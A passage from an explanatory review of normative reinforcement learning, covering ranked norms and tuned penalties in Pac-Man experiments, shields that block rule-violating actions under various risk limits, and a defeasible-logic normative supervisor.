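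These guarantees require a lot of computation. Finding the penalties for the two conflicting norms took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the merchant's world is small. In the worst case, the number of policies on the hull grows exponentially with the number of states, and each new norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton.

### The parked car

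A more basic problem, which faster computers would not solve, is that a strict ranking can keep an agent from doing its task at all. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Driving always carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, the car never leaves it.

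The slipping robot has the same problem. It enters the room on 5% of its trips along the compliant route, so that route has a violation Q-value of −0.045. The short route has −0.90 and waiting has 0, so the robot waits forever, and would do so even if a delivery earned 10 million. With a fixed penalty between 2.57 and 131, it delivers parcels. To reproduce the ranking, the penalty would have to exceed 131, or 6.5 million if the robot slipped only once in a million trips.

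This happened when Neufeld tried the ranked agent in a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, using a formula to estimate the Q-values because a table would have been too large. Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not break the norm. Errors in the estimated Q-values can cause this even when there is no real risk. If the delivery robot never slips but estimates the compliant route at −0.001 and waiting at 0, it will wait under a strict ranking, even though the difference is tiny.

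One remedy is to let the agent ignore small differences in compliance. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes several ways to do this. An absolute threshold accepts every action above a fixed value. Absolute slack accepts every action within a fixed distance of the best, and relative slack accepts those within a percentage of the best.

With a threshold of −0.05 or an absolute slack of 0.05, the slipping robot accepts the compliant route, rejects the short one and delivers the parcel. Relative slack doesn't help, because the best value is 0 and any percentage of 0 is 0. With the same threshold or absolute slack, a robot that slips on 10% of its trips would stay in the depot again, so the designer needs to know roughly how often the robot slips, just as with a penalty. The agent can also use the slack again at every step, so its total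 expected violations may exceed the amount allowed for one action.

Schiehl tried ranked neural networks with a tolerance of this kind in a larger maze. The networks won only 3% of their games and ate 1.19 ghosts per game, slightly more than a network trained without the norm. This is weak evidence about ranking, because the network without the norm won only 17% of its games.

Another remedy is to rank an obligation to act above the prohibition. The merchant left home because reaching the market before sunset came first. Suppose the slipping robot's delivery deadline ranks above the norm against entering the room. If the deadline bell rings on the seventh action, the robot sets off at once and takes the compliant route, which is fast enough and has the lower risk of entering the room. If the bell rings on the fifth action, only the short route is fast enough, and the robot goes through the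 room every time.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues use a similar idea for a simulated car, but put it inside a single safety objective. The car loses 2,000 points for colliding or leaving the road, and up to 0.7 points per step for driving below 20 km/h. It gains points for keeping to the centre of its lane and the right-hand side of the road. Parking therefore scores worse on safety than careful driving, at least in their simulator, where nothing happens by chance.

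### A relaxed ranking

Neufeld and colleagues concluded that a small increase in violations of an important norm is sometimes worth accepting for a large improvement elsewhere. They no longer derive penalties from a strict ranking. The designer writes a formula that scores finished policies, and software searches for penalties that produce a policy with a high score. The formula in their experiments was

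score = E[return] / R_max + the sum over all norms of b^rank × E[1 − violations / most possible violations]

R_max is the highest possible return. The lowest-ranked norm has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and norms can share a rank. The designer chooses b, which is at least 1. If b is very large, the best policy is the same as under a strict ranking. If b is close to 1, all the norms and the task have similar weight.

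For the slipping robot, R_max is 8.10, and the robot can enter the room at most once per episode. The scores for two values of b are:

| Policy | b = 10 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compliant route | 10.23 | 19.73 |
| Waiting | 10.00 | 20.00 |

The compliant route is best until b reaches 14.6, and waiting is best after that. With a single norm, the formula amounts to a penalty in different units. Setting b to 10 corresponds to a penalty of 90 for entering the room, and 14.6 corresponds to the earlier limit of 131. The new units have the advantage that the limit for b stays the same if a delivery earns 20 instead of 10, while the limit for the penalty doubles. The limit for b still depends on how often the robot slips.

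The search treats each penalty as a setting to tune. For each set of norms, the software ran 100 trials. In each trial, it picked penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with them, tested each agent for 1,000 games and calculated the average score with b = 10. It used the results of earlier trials to choose the next penalties. This avoids computing the convex hull but still takes a lot of computation. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single core, so a full search at that length would need around 2,500 core-hours. The search also may not try the best penalties.

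A search for the merchant's penalties, run as a check, found different values from the exact method, which looks for the smallest penalties, but the merchant learned the same policy with either set.

### Results in Pac-Man

Their main tests used a Pac-Man maze of 5 × 18 cells with two ghosts and two power pellets, so that Pac-Man could eat up to four ghosts per game. They combined four norms:

- Vegan: never eat a ghost.
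- Vegetarian: the same, except that a permission allows Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Pause: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

The norm "hungry" ranked above the prohibitions. The researchers trained agents with deep Q-networks (DQNs) and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Each row below shows averages for 20 separately trained agents, each tested for 10,000 games. "Missed deadlines" are violations of "hungry", and all violation figures are per game.

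| Norms | Method | Missed deadlines | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 (1.85 orange) | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 (1.82 orange) | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
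| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan, pause | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan, pause | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

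Agents trained with the vegan norm almost never violated it. With DQN, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.009 per game, while the score fell from 1,490 to 869. The agent lost 621 points, less than the roughly 740 it had been earning from ghosts, and it won more games than before. Compliance therefore removed the reward for the forbidden act without making the agent worse at the rest of the game. Unlike the penalised agents in NormGym, the vegan agents did not give up on the task.

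This result used a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the reward for eating a ghost. In the search, larger penalties reduced violations and score until both levelled off, as expected once the penalty is well above the break-even point.

With the vegetarian norm, DQN and PPO agents differed mainly in how they used the permission to eat blue ghosts. DQN agents ate 1.90 per game, slightly more than without norms. PPO agents ate only 0.73, which explains much of their lower score. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had more trouble using the information it received to tell the ghosts apart.

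"Hungry" and "vegan" conflict, and because "hungry" ranks higher, Pac-Man should eat exactly one ghost. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the "hungry" deadline in 4% of games. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. In 1.6%, it ate a ghost but still missed the deadline, breaking both norms.

DQN largely failed at this, missing the deadline in 41% of games and winning only 18%. The comparison is not quite even, because the search chose these penalties using PPO. But DQN also did much worse than PPO in preliminary tests with penalties set by hand. Its results improved considerably when the "pause" norm was added, though it is unclear why.

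When Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost, he can satisfy "hungry" without breaking the other norm. The DQN agents still missed 17% of deadlines and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. A second set of penalties reduced these figures to 8% and 0.05 but also lowered the score by 3%. The first set was therefore much worse than the best available, even by the researchers' own formula.

The researchers used the same pair of norms to test how much the choice of b matters. Raising b gave "hungry" more weight, but compliance with it improved only marginally, while violations of the vegetarian norm rose sharply. The score also rose because the agent ate more ghosts. This supports the case for relaxing the ranking, because near the strict end the agent gives up a lot of compliance with one norm for a tiny gain on another. However, the researchers only rescored the trials from the search with b = 10, and new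 searches with larger values might have found better policies.

Finally, they trained DQN agents on images of the game, together with the states of the automata. Under the vegan norm, these agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game. Under the vegetarian norm, they ate 0.10 orange ghosts, about twice as many as before, because frightened ghosts turn pale blue or pale orange, which are hard to tell apart. With "hungry" alone, they missed 14% of deadlines and won 65% of games, although the best agents missed 7% and won 86%.

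Training on images failed for the remaining sets of norms, all of which combine "hungry" with a prohibition. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes only when the score reaches 100, too late for the agents to connect it with their earlier choices. The formula for relaxing the ranking doesn't help, because it can only select from policies the agents have learned.

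## How does a shield block violating actions, and what does it guarantee?

Penalties, caps and rankings work through what the agent learns, so an agent that has learned badly, or has barely started, can still break the norm. A shield is a separate component that checks actions against a rule, whatever the agent has learned, and blocks those that would break the rule or make breaking it unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea from research on enforcing rules on other kinds of software while it runs.

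### Computing the safe actions

Before training begins, software computes the shield from the rule and an abstract model of the environment. The rule is written as an automaton, like the one for "never enter the room" with its states "clean" and "broken". The model lists what can happen after each action, without rewards or probabilities. It can be coarse and can include events that never occur, but it must include every event that can occur.

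The software combines these inputs into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among the possible outcomes, and the agent loses if the automaton ever reaches "broken". A backward search finds the states from which the environment can force a loss. It starts with the states in which the rule is already broken, then repeatedly adds any state in which every action could lead to a state already found, until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can always keep the rule. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in this region.

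For the delivery robot that never slips, the search starts with the forbidden room. It adds the position outside the door, because the robot's only action there leads inside. It doesn't add the depot, where the robot can wait or take the compliant route. The shield therefore stops the robot from leaving the depot by the short route. A filter that blocked only the door would let the robot reach the position outside it, where the robot would have no allowed action. With the shield, the robot's best return is 5.90, and nobody has to choose a penalty.

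Planning ahead is harder in Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example, where a 100-litre tank must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The resulting game has 602 states. Its shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The agent can still learn which water levels save the most energy.

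Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct, meaning that no agent can break the rule while using it. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice.

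If the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, the agent learns as if the unsafe ones didn't exist. Its learning algorithm has to accept a list that changes from state to state, and versions of several common algorithms can do this. If the shield instead corrects unsafe actions after the agent chooses them, it works with any agent, including one that has finished training and receives no information about the shield. But the designer then has to decide what the agent should learn from an action it chose but didn't perform.

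Suppose the robot chooses the short route and the shield sends it along the compliant one. If the learning algorithm credits the reward to the robot's original choice, both routes have a Q-value of 5.90 and the robot may go on choosing the short route forever. This is harmless while the shield is on, but if someone removes it, the robot will walk into the room when it chooses that route. The designer can instead penalise each rejected choice, which teaches the robot to avoid the short route without ever entering the room. Even then, the final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid every unsafe action, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training, with or without the penalty.

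The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a review by several of the method's developers, recommends crediting the reward to the action the agent actually performed. Learning algorithms that converge in ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with a shield, provided the shield's corrections don't change over time and the agent's state includes the shield's state.

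### Tolerating some risk

This kind of shield treats every possible outcome alike, however improbable. If the robot slips into the room on 5% of its trips along the compliant route, the environment can win the game by making it slip, so the shield blocks both routes and the robot stays in the depot forever. A strict ranking and a penalty above 131 had the same effect.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that tolerates some risk. It needs a model with probabilities. For each action, the software calculates the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield then compares this risk with that of the safest available action and allows the action if

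δ × (its risk) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield allows only the safest actions; at 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest; and at 0, it blocks nothing. At least one action always remains, because the shield allows the safest action for every δ.

A relative test suits situations where every action is dangerous, but like relative slack in a ranking, it doesn't help the slipping robot. Waiting carries no risk, so the shield blocks the compliant route for every δ above 0. The robot needs an absolute limit, like the one in Koenighofer and colleagues' review. Their shield allows an action if the agent can then keep the probability of a violation over a fixed number of steps at or below a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 allows the compliant route and blocks the short route, whose risk is 1.

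| Shield | Short route | Compliant route | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, robot never slips | Blocked | Allowed | 5.90 |
| Absolute, robot slips 5% of the time | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Relative, any δ above 0, same slip | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Risk threshold of 0.1, same slip | Blocked | Allowed | 5.90 |

Koenighofer and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated delivery drone, which the wind pushed off course with a probability of 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest path between two buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew around them and received less reward.

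The fixed number of steps matters because small risks add up. A robot with a 5% chance of slipping into the room on each trip will eventually enter it if it makes deliveries for long enough, so a threshold with no time limit would be almost as restrictive as an absolute shield. The designer can set the limit to the length of a mission or the battery life.

Calculating the probabilities takes more computation than the backward search, but the model can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. In Jansen and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the model includes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and how the ghosts tend to move, which the software learns by observing them. It ignores which food pellets remain. Tracking each pellet would double the number of states, and leaving them out made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

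### Risk per step and risk per episode

A shield can limit the risk of every action and still let the agent exceed the limit for the whole episode. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a day and should have at most a 10% chance of entering the room that day. Each trip passes the test because the compliant route has a risk of 5% and the robot could avoid all further risk by waiting for the rest of the day. But if the robot makes all ten trips, its chance of entering the room at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

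Koenighofer and colleagues discuss a similar example and accept this weakness. A shield that took earlier risks into account would restrict an agent because of dangers the agent had already survived, and such shields tend to be cautious and hard to compute. Their shield allows any action after which the agent could still meet the limit, even if the agent never does.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk for the whole episode by adding a number to the agent's state, which they call the safety level. It is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur, and it starts at the limit for the episode. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a safety level for each state that might follow. These levels must satisfy two conditions:

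- Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no higher than the current level.
- No level is lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

On its first trip of the day, the robot starts with a level of 0.1. If it slips, the violation has happened and the level has to be 1. If it doesn't, the new level q must satisfy 0.05 × 1 + 0.95q ≤ 0.1, so q can be at most 0.0526. This is enough for a second trip, after which the level drops to 0.0028 if the robot doesn't slip. A third trip would need a level of at least 0.05, so the robot must wait, or set out with a probability of no more than 5.5%. The total risk of slipping over the first two trips is 9.75%.

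Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys these conditions stays within the limit, so the guarantee holds throughout training. They also prove that the best policy under the shield is as good as the best safe policy, or nearly as good if the software only approximates the smallest achievable risks. These approximations must not be lower than the true values. Ordinary value iteration starts from 0 and works upwards, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. The researchers therefore use variants that provide an upper bound.

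Like a cap on expected violations, this shield lets an agent use its whole allowance. With a limit of 0.1 and a single delivery, the slipping robot's best policy is to take the short route 5.3% of the time and the compliant route otherwise, which gives a return of 6.02. Unlike a robot trained with a Lagrangian method, a robot with this shield cannot exceed the limit while it is learning.

### Why safety and freedom conflict

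An absolute shield is safe and never interferes with an agent that would have kept the rule anyway. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, asked whether a shield that tolerates some risk can do both. They treat a shield as a function that takes the history of the episode and the agent's next choice, and returns either the same choice or a different one. The choice may be random, such as "the short route with probability 0.2". They then define two properties:

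- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent's probability of a violation stays within the limit.
- Strong permissiveness: if a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes its choices.

If the limit is 0, the absolute shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can have both.

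The proof also applies to the delivery robot. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the day's only parcel is for Anna or Ben, and the robot may enter the room with a probability of at most 50%. For either customer, it can go through the room or avoid it. A robot that goes through for only one of the customers meets the limit, but one that goes through for both always enters the room and exceeds it. When Anna's parcel arrives, the shield has no evidence of what the robot would have done with Ben's. If it blocks the room for either customer, it interferes with a robot that would have met the limit. If it blocks the room for neither, it allows the robot that always enters.

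A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. It adds up the extra risk of the agent's choices so far, weighted by the probability of reaching each choice, and intervenes when the total exceeds the allowance. It never interferes with a safe policy, but in this example it lets the robot go through the room for both customers. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other paths, so it is always safe, but here it blocks the room for both customers.

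What they call saturated shields fall between these two. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. One such shield allows the room only for Anna, another allows it only for Ben, and others divide the risk between them. Heck and colleagues prove that every environment has a saturated shield, but they have no algorithm that constructs one outright.

The software instead approaches one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a record of the agent's choices. It allows a choice if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would permit stays within the limit. The order matters because allowing the room for Anna leaves too little of the permitted risk to allow it for Ben. The software can also collect the record while the agent is running, but it must update the shield only between episodes.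 If it updated the shield during an episode, it would allow the room for whichever customer's parcel had just arrived, and the robot could always go through.

The safety level seems to avoid the impossibility result, since Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield is safe and still allows the best safe policy. The shield can do this because it gets more information from the agent. Before the coin toss, the robot must set one safety level for Anna's parcel and another for Ben's, and the two must average no more than 0.5. The agent therefore commits in advance to what it will do on both paths, whereas Heck and colleagues' shields work with an agent that only chooses actions.

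Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four environments. The table shows results for a drone that delivers parcels and ignores the risk of a crash. Each cell gives the probability of a crash, then the share of the drone's choices that the shield allowed. Without a shield, the drone crashes with a probability of 24.0%. The "additive" shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield that allows actions whose risk is within a fixed distance of the lowest risk.

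| Limit | Absolute | Additive | Built from a record | Built while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 20.7% | 0.1%, 21.1% | 1.0%, 21.8% | 0.9%, 21.4% |
| 5% | 0%, 20.7% | 0.1%, 21.1% | 5.0%, 25.9% | 4.9%, 25.4% |
| 20% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% | 16.0%, 53.8% |

The additive shield was hard to adjust. It blocked almost as much as the absolute shield at the two lower limits, but at the highest limit it blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. The relative shield did no better than the absolute one in any of the four environments, because the agent could avoid risk completely in all of them. The new shields stayed within every limit and used most of the risk it allowed, but they weren't always more permissive. For a safer drone, which crashed only 1.4% of the time without a shield, the additive shield allowed every choice at the 20% limit without exceeding it, while the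 shield built from a record still blocked 14.5% of choices.

The shield often needed to remember the history. A version that considered only the current state allowed 23.9% of the first drone's choices at the 20% limit, while the version with memory allowed 65.6%. The computational overhead was moderate. In the slowest case, the shield that updated itself between episodes still checked about 700 choices per second.

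### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees are theorems about a model, and they apply to a real agent only if four assumptions hold.

A shield's guarantee depends on a correct model. If the model for an absolute shield leaves out the possibility of slipping, the shield allows the compliant route and the robot enters the room on 5% of its trips. An error can also disable the shield, because Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent and blocks nothing afterwards. For example, if the water level rose by 3 litres in one second, contradicting the model, the agent could then let the tank overflow. A shield with a risk threshold also needs the right probabilities. If the robot slips on 15% of its trips but the model's figure is 5%, a shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows a route it should block.

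The labels have to be correct as well. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) deals with noisy sensors by using the probabilities of what they detect. Its shield makes an action less likely the more dangerous it appears, instead of removing it. This handles uncertainty better, but the agent can still take a dangerous action.

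The rule has to be a safety property, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Never enter the room" is a safety property, and so is "deliver before the bell". If the bell rings on the seventh action and the robot never slips, a shield for both rules blocks the short route and waiting, since a robot that waits even once delivers too late. "Deliver eventually" isn't a safety property, because a robot that has waited for a thousand steps might still deliver on the next. For rules like this, a shield can only keep the agent out of states where success has become impossible, such as one with a flat battery. The agent has to do the rest by itself, and it will eventually succeed if it keeps trying every available action. Norms with exceptions, or norms that apply only after a violation, are awkward to write as the formulas a shield uses.

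Finally, the agent has to start in a state from which it can keep the rule. If somebody switches the robot on outside the door to the room, no shield can help. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for agents outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action left.

### Building a shield from data

A correct model is the hardest of these assumptions to meet in reinforcement learning. The designer can build the shield from probabilities estimated from data, but those estimates can be too low. Suppose the robot's true probability of slipping is 15% and the designer has 20 test runs. The runs have a 40% chance of containing two slips or fewer, in which case the estimate is 10% or less and a shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows the route.

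*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range. Software samples every action in every state many times, usually in a simulator, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome. These intervals define a robust Markov decision process, in which an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities within them. The shield works like the one with safety levels, which this paper calls violation budgets, but calculates every risk for the worst case.

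If the robot slips in 5 of 100 test runs, the 95% confidence interval for its slip probability is 1.6% to 11.3%. The shield blocks the route because the upper end is above the 10% limit, even though the estimate is only 5%. With 10 slips in 200 runs, the interval narrows to 2.4% to 9.0%, and the shield allows the route.

The guarantee is now statistical. All the true probabilities lie within their intervals with a confidence chosen by the designer, and if they do, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit during and after training. The shield also permits every policy that would be safe in the worst case, so it becomes less restrictive as the intervals shrink.

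The agent, or a simulator, still has to try dangerous actions to collect the data. Data alone also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so the designer must either know which outcomes can follow each action or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, for example, 300 trips without a slip are good evidence that the robot never slips, because a robot that could slip would complete all 300 without slipping less than 5% of the time.

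Hamel-De le Court, Badings and their co-authors tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety requirement wherever the software could build them. Shields built from plain estimates often failed to meet it with small or medium samples, although their agents earned high rewards. With little data, the robust shields made agents so cautious that rewards were low, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. With enough data, rewards came close to those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The safety figures are rough because the researchers measured each one over only 15 episodes and repeated the experiment three times.

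### RECREG

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the separate data collection and lets the agent learn what is dangerous as it acts. The agent simultaneously learns a task policy for earning rewards and a backup policy solely for avoiding violations. Before each action of the task policy, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent took that action and then followed the backup policy for the rest of the episode. If this probability is below the limit for the current step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

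RECREG controls the total risk by keeping the sum of the limits for each step at or below the limit for the episode. The simplest way to set these limits is to give each step an equal share, but this can be far too strict. If the robot may have a 10% risk over ten deliveries, each delivery gets 1%, and the shield never allows a trip with a 5% risk. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a better scheme, which subtracts only the risk the agent has taken and adjusts the remainder given that no violation occurred. For the robot, this gives the same figures as the safety level did: 0.1 before the first trip, 0.0526 after it and 0.0028 after the second.

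Their theorem guarantees that the shielded agent stays within the limit for the episode, whatever its task policy, if the limits for the steps add up correctly and the backup policy would also stay within the limit from the start. These conditions are enough when the backup policy carries no risk of its own, such as waiting in the depot, but as stated they seem too weak when it does. Suppose the limit is 10%, the step limits are 4% and 6%, and the robot's first move unavoidably carries a 9% risk. That move fails the test, but the backup policy has no alternative and makes it anyway. If the task policy then chooses an action with a 5% risk, the shield allows it, and the total risk comes to nearly 14%. The designer would first have to deduct the unavoidable 9% from the 10% limit.

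What RECREG guarantees depends on how much the designer knows:

- In exact mode, the software knows the true probabilities and the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- In model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from its own experience. The guarantee holds with high probability, but only once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- In model-free mode, the agent learns the risk of each action directly, much as it learns Q-values. The agent meets the limit once learning has converged, with no promise about how soon.

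"Often enough" can mean a very large number of times. The bound for model-based mode grows with (H/ε)², where H is the number of steps within which a danger must appear and ε is the error the designer accepts in the estimated risk. With H = 20 and ε = 0.01, this factor alone is 4 million, and the bound multiplies it by the number of states. In practice the agent needs far less experience than this. RECREG removes the need for a model, but until the agent has gained some experience, the shield may let through dangerous actions that a shield with a correct model would block.

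RECREG also trains the task policy to avoid rejected actions by setting their Q-values to 0, the lowest possible value if no reward is negative. The agent then stops choosing these actions, so it depends less on the shield.

In tests on small environments, agents in both learning modes nearly always reached the required level of safety by the end of training. The exceptions were mainly in the larger ones. Lagrangian methods and other alternatives were less consistent, and those that met the requirement often earned less reward. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with the safety-level shield, which they had helped develop, using the true probabilities for both.

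| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: return, safety | Safety levels: return, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −26.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00, 100% | 0.93, 97.8% |
| Grid world with bombs | 99% | 26.3, 99.7% | 19.0, 98.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.966, 99.3% |

Each method missed the requirement once, by no more than the measurement error. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, even though only the safety-level shield guarantees that the best safe policy remains available. This is probably because an agent with safety levels must choose a level for every possible next state as well as an action, which makes the best policy harder to find.

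For video games and robots with cameras, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural-network model of its environment. The shield uses this model to simulate what might follow each action. In the submarine game Seaquest, agents earned more reward than those trained with two comparable methods and had few violations. However, the guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough, which nobody can check in advance.

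Other methods for unknown environments also replace the model with a different assumption. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses statistical models with uncertainty estimates to learn how a continuous system moves, but it needs a safe backup policy from the start. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately the agent has learned the risk of its backup actions, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows a set of features from which the transition probabilities follow by a linear formula. Their software can then certify, with a chosen confidence, a set of states in which the agent can probably stay safe for a given number of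 steps. In practice, they use a shield that keeps updating from the same data, which the certificate doesn't automatically cover.

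## How does a normative supervisor decide which actions to block?

Traffic law and most other bodies of norms consist of many short rules, some of which define terms, make exceptions to other rules or take priority over them. A normative supervisor takes the norms in roughly that form, whereas a shield enforces a rule that the designer has written as a formula or an automaton. In each state, the supervisor works out which actions the norms forbid and removes them, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value among those left.

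### Why a single formula is awkward

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that no temporal logic operator can mean "it is obligatory that". Their proof uses the fact that the negation of an obligation is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every episode complies with it. If such an operator existed, a formula would be true whenever the agent complied with the obligation, and its negation would be true whenever the agent complied with the permission. Both would then be true of any episode in which the agent met the obligation, which is a contradiction.

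A formula can still describe the episodes in which an agent complies. For "stop at a red light", it is G(red → stop). Any exception has to go into the condition. If drivers may turn right when it is safe, the formula becomes

G(red ∧ ¬(safe ∧ right) → stop)

and if a road sign can withdraw that permission, it becomes

G(red ∧ ¬(safe ∧ right ∧ ¬sign) → stop)

The designer has to rewrite the formula for each new exception or priority, and replace each legal category with the plain facts that count as instances of it. An algorithm by Neufeld and colleagues can do this work. It goes through every combination of labels, uses a theorem prover to check whether a state with those labels violates a norm, and adds each violating combination to a list of states to avoid. It has to run only once, before training, but each added label doubles the number of combinations, so 20 labels produce about a million.

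Norms about actions are harder because the labels describe only states. The algorithm has to describe an action by the labels before and after it, and two actions can fit the same description. In one test, a norm forbade the merchant that gathers goods from felling a tree while carrying wood. The formula described felling as being at a tree and then at cut wood. But this also fits walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already contains wood, so the formula would forbid that too. Recording the last action as a label would remove the ambiguity but would create more combinations.

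Contrary-to-duty obligations are hard to capture in a formula even with perfect labels. A single formula that requires full compliance keeps the merchant at home, because it would have to cross a dangerous area, and gives it no reason to give up its goods once it is in one. A weaker formula could let the merchant enter a dangerous area as long as it then gives up its goods. But then the prohibition on entering has no effect, and the merchant's best route goes through two dangerous areas. The supervisor avoids this problem by reasoning with the norms directly.

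### Rules that can give way

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the supervisor in 2021. It uses defeasible deontic logic, in which further information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three types of rule:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. For example, a sparrow is a bird.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. For example, birds fly.
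- A defeater (⇝) blocks a conclusion without establishing the opposite. For example, if a bird is a penguin, this blocks the conclusion that it flies.

The designer can also give one rule priority over another, so that it prevails when both apply and conflict. The designer usually writes obligations and prohibitions as defeasible rules, to allow for later exceptions, and permissions as defeaters.

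The theorem prover SPINdle derives the conclusions. To conclude that something is obligatory, it needs a strict or defeasible rule with that conclusion whose conditions all hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either not apply or lose to an applicable rule with higher priority. An action is forbidden if the prover can conclude that not doing it is obligatory.

### A red light, step by step

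Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a red light, and local law allows drivers to turn right on red when it is safe. The car can stay where it is, turn right or drive straight on. It has learned Q-values of 5, 6 and 8 for these actions. The designer writes four rules:

1. red ⇒ O(¬enter). At a red light, do not enter the junction.
2. O(¬enter) ⇒ O(¬straight). Driving straight on counts as entering the junction, so a ban on entering is also a ban on driving straight on.
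3. O(¬enter) ⇒ O(¬right). Turning right also counts as entering.
4. red, safe ⇝ O(right). At a red light, turning right is permitted if it is safe.

Because rule 4 is a defeater, it never makes a right turn obligatory. It only opposes the conclusion that a right turn is forbidden.

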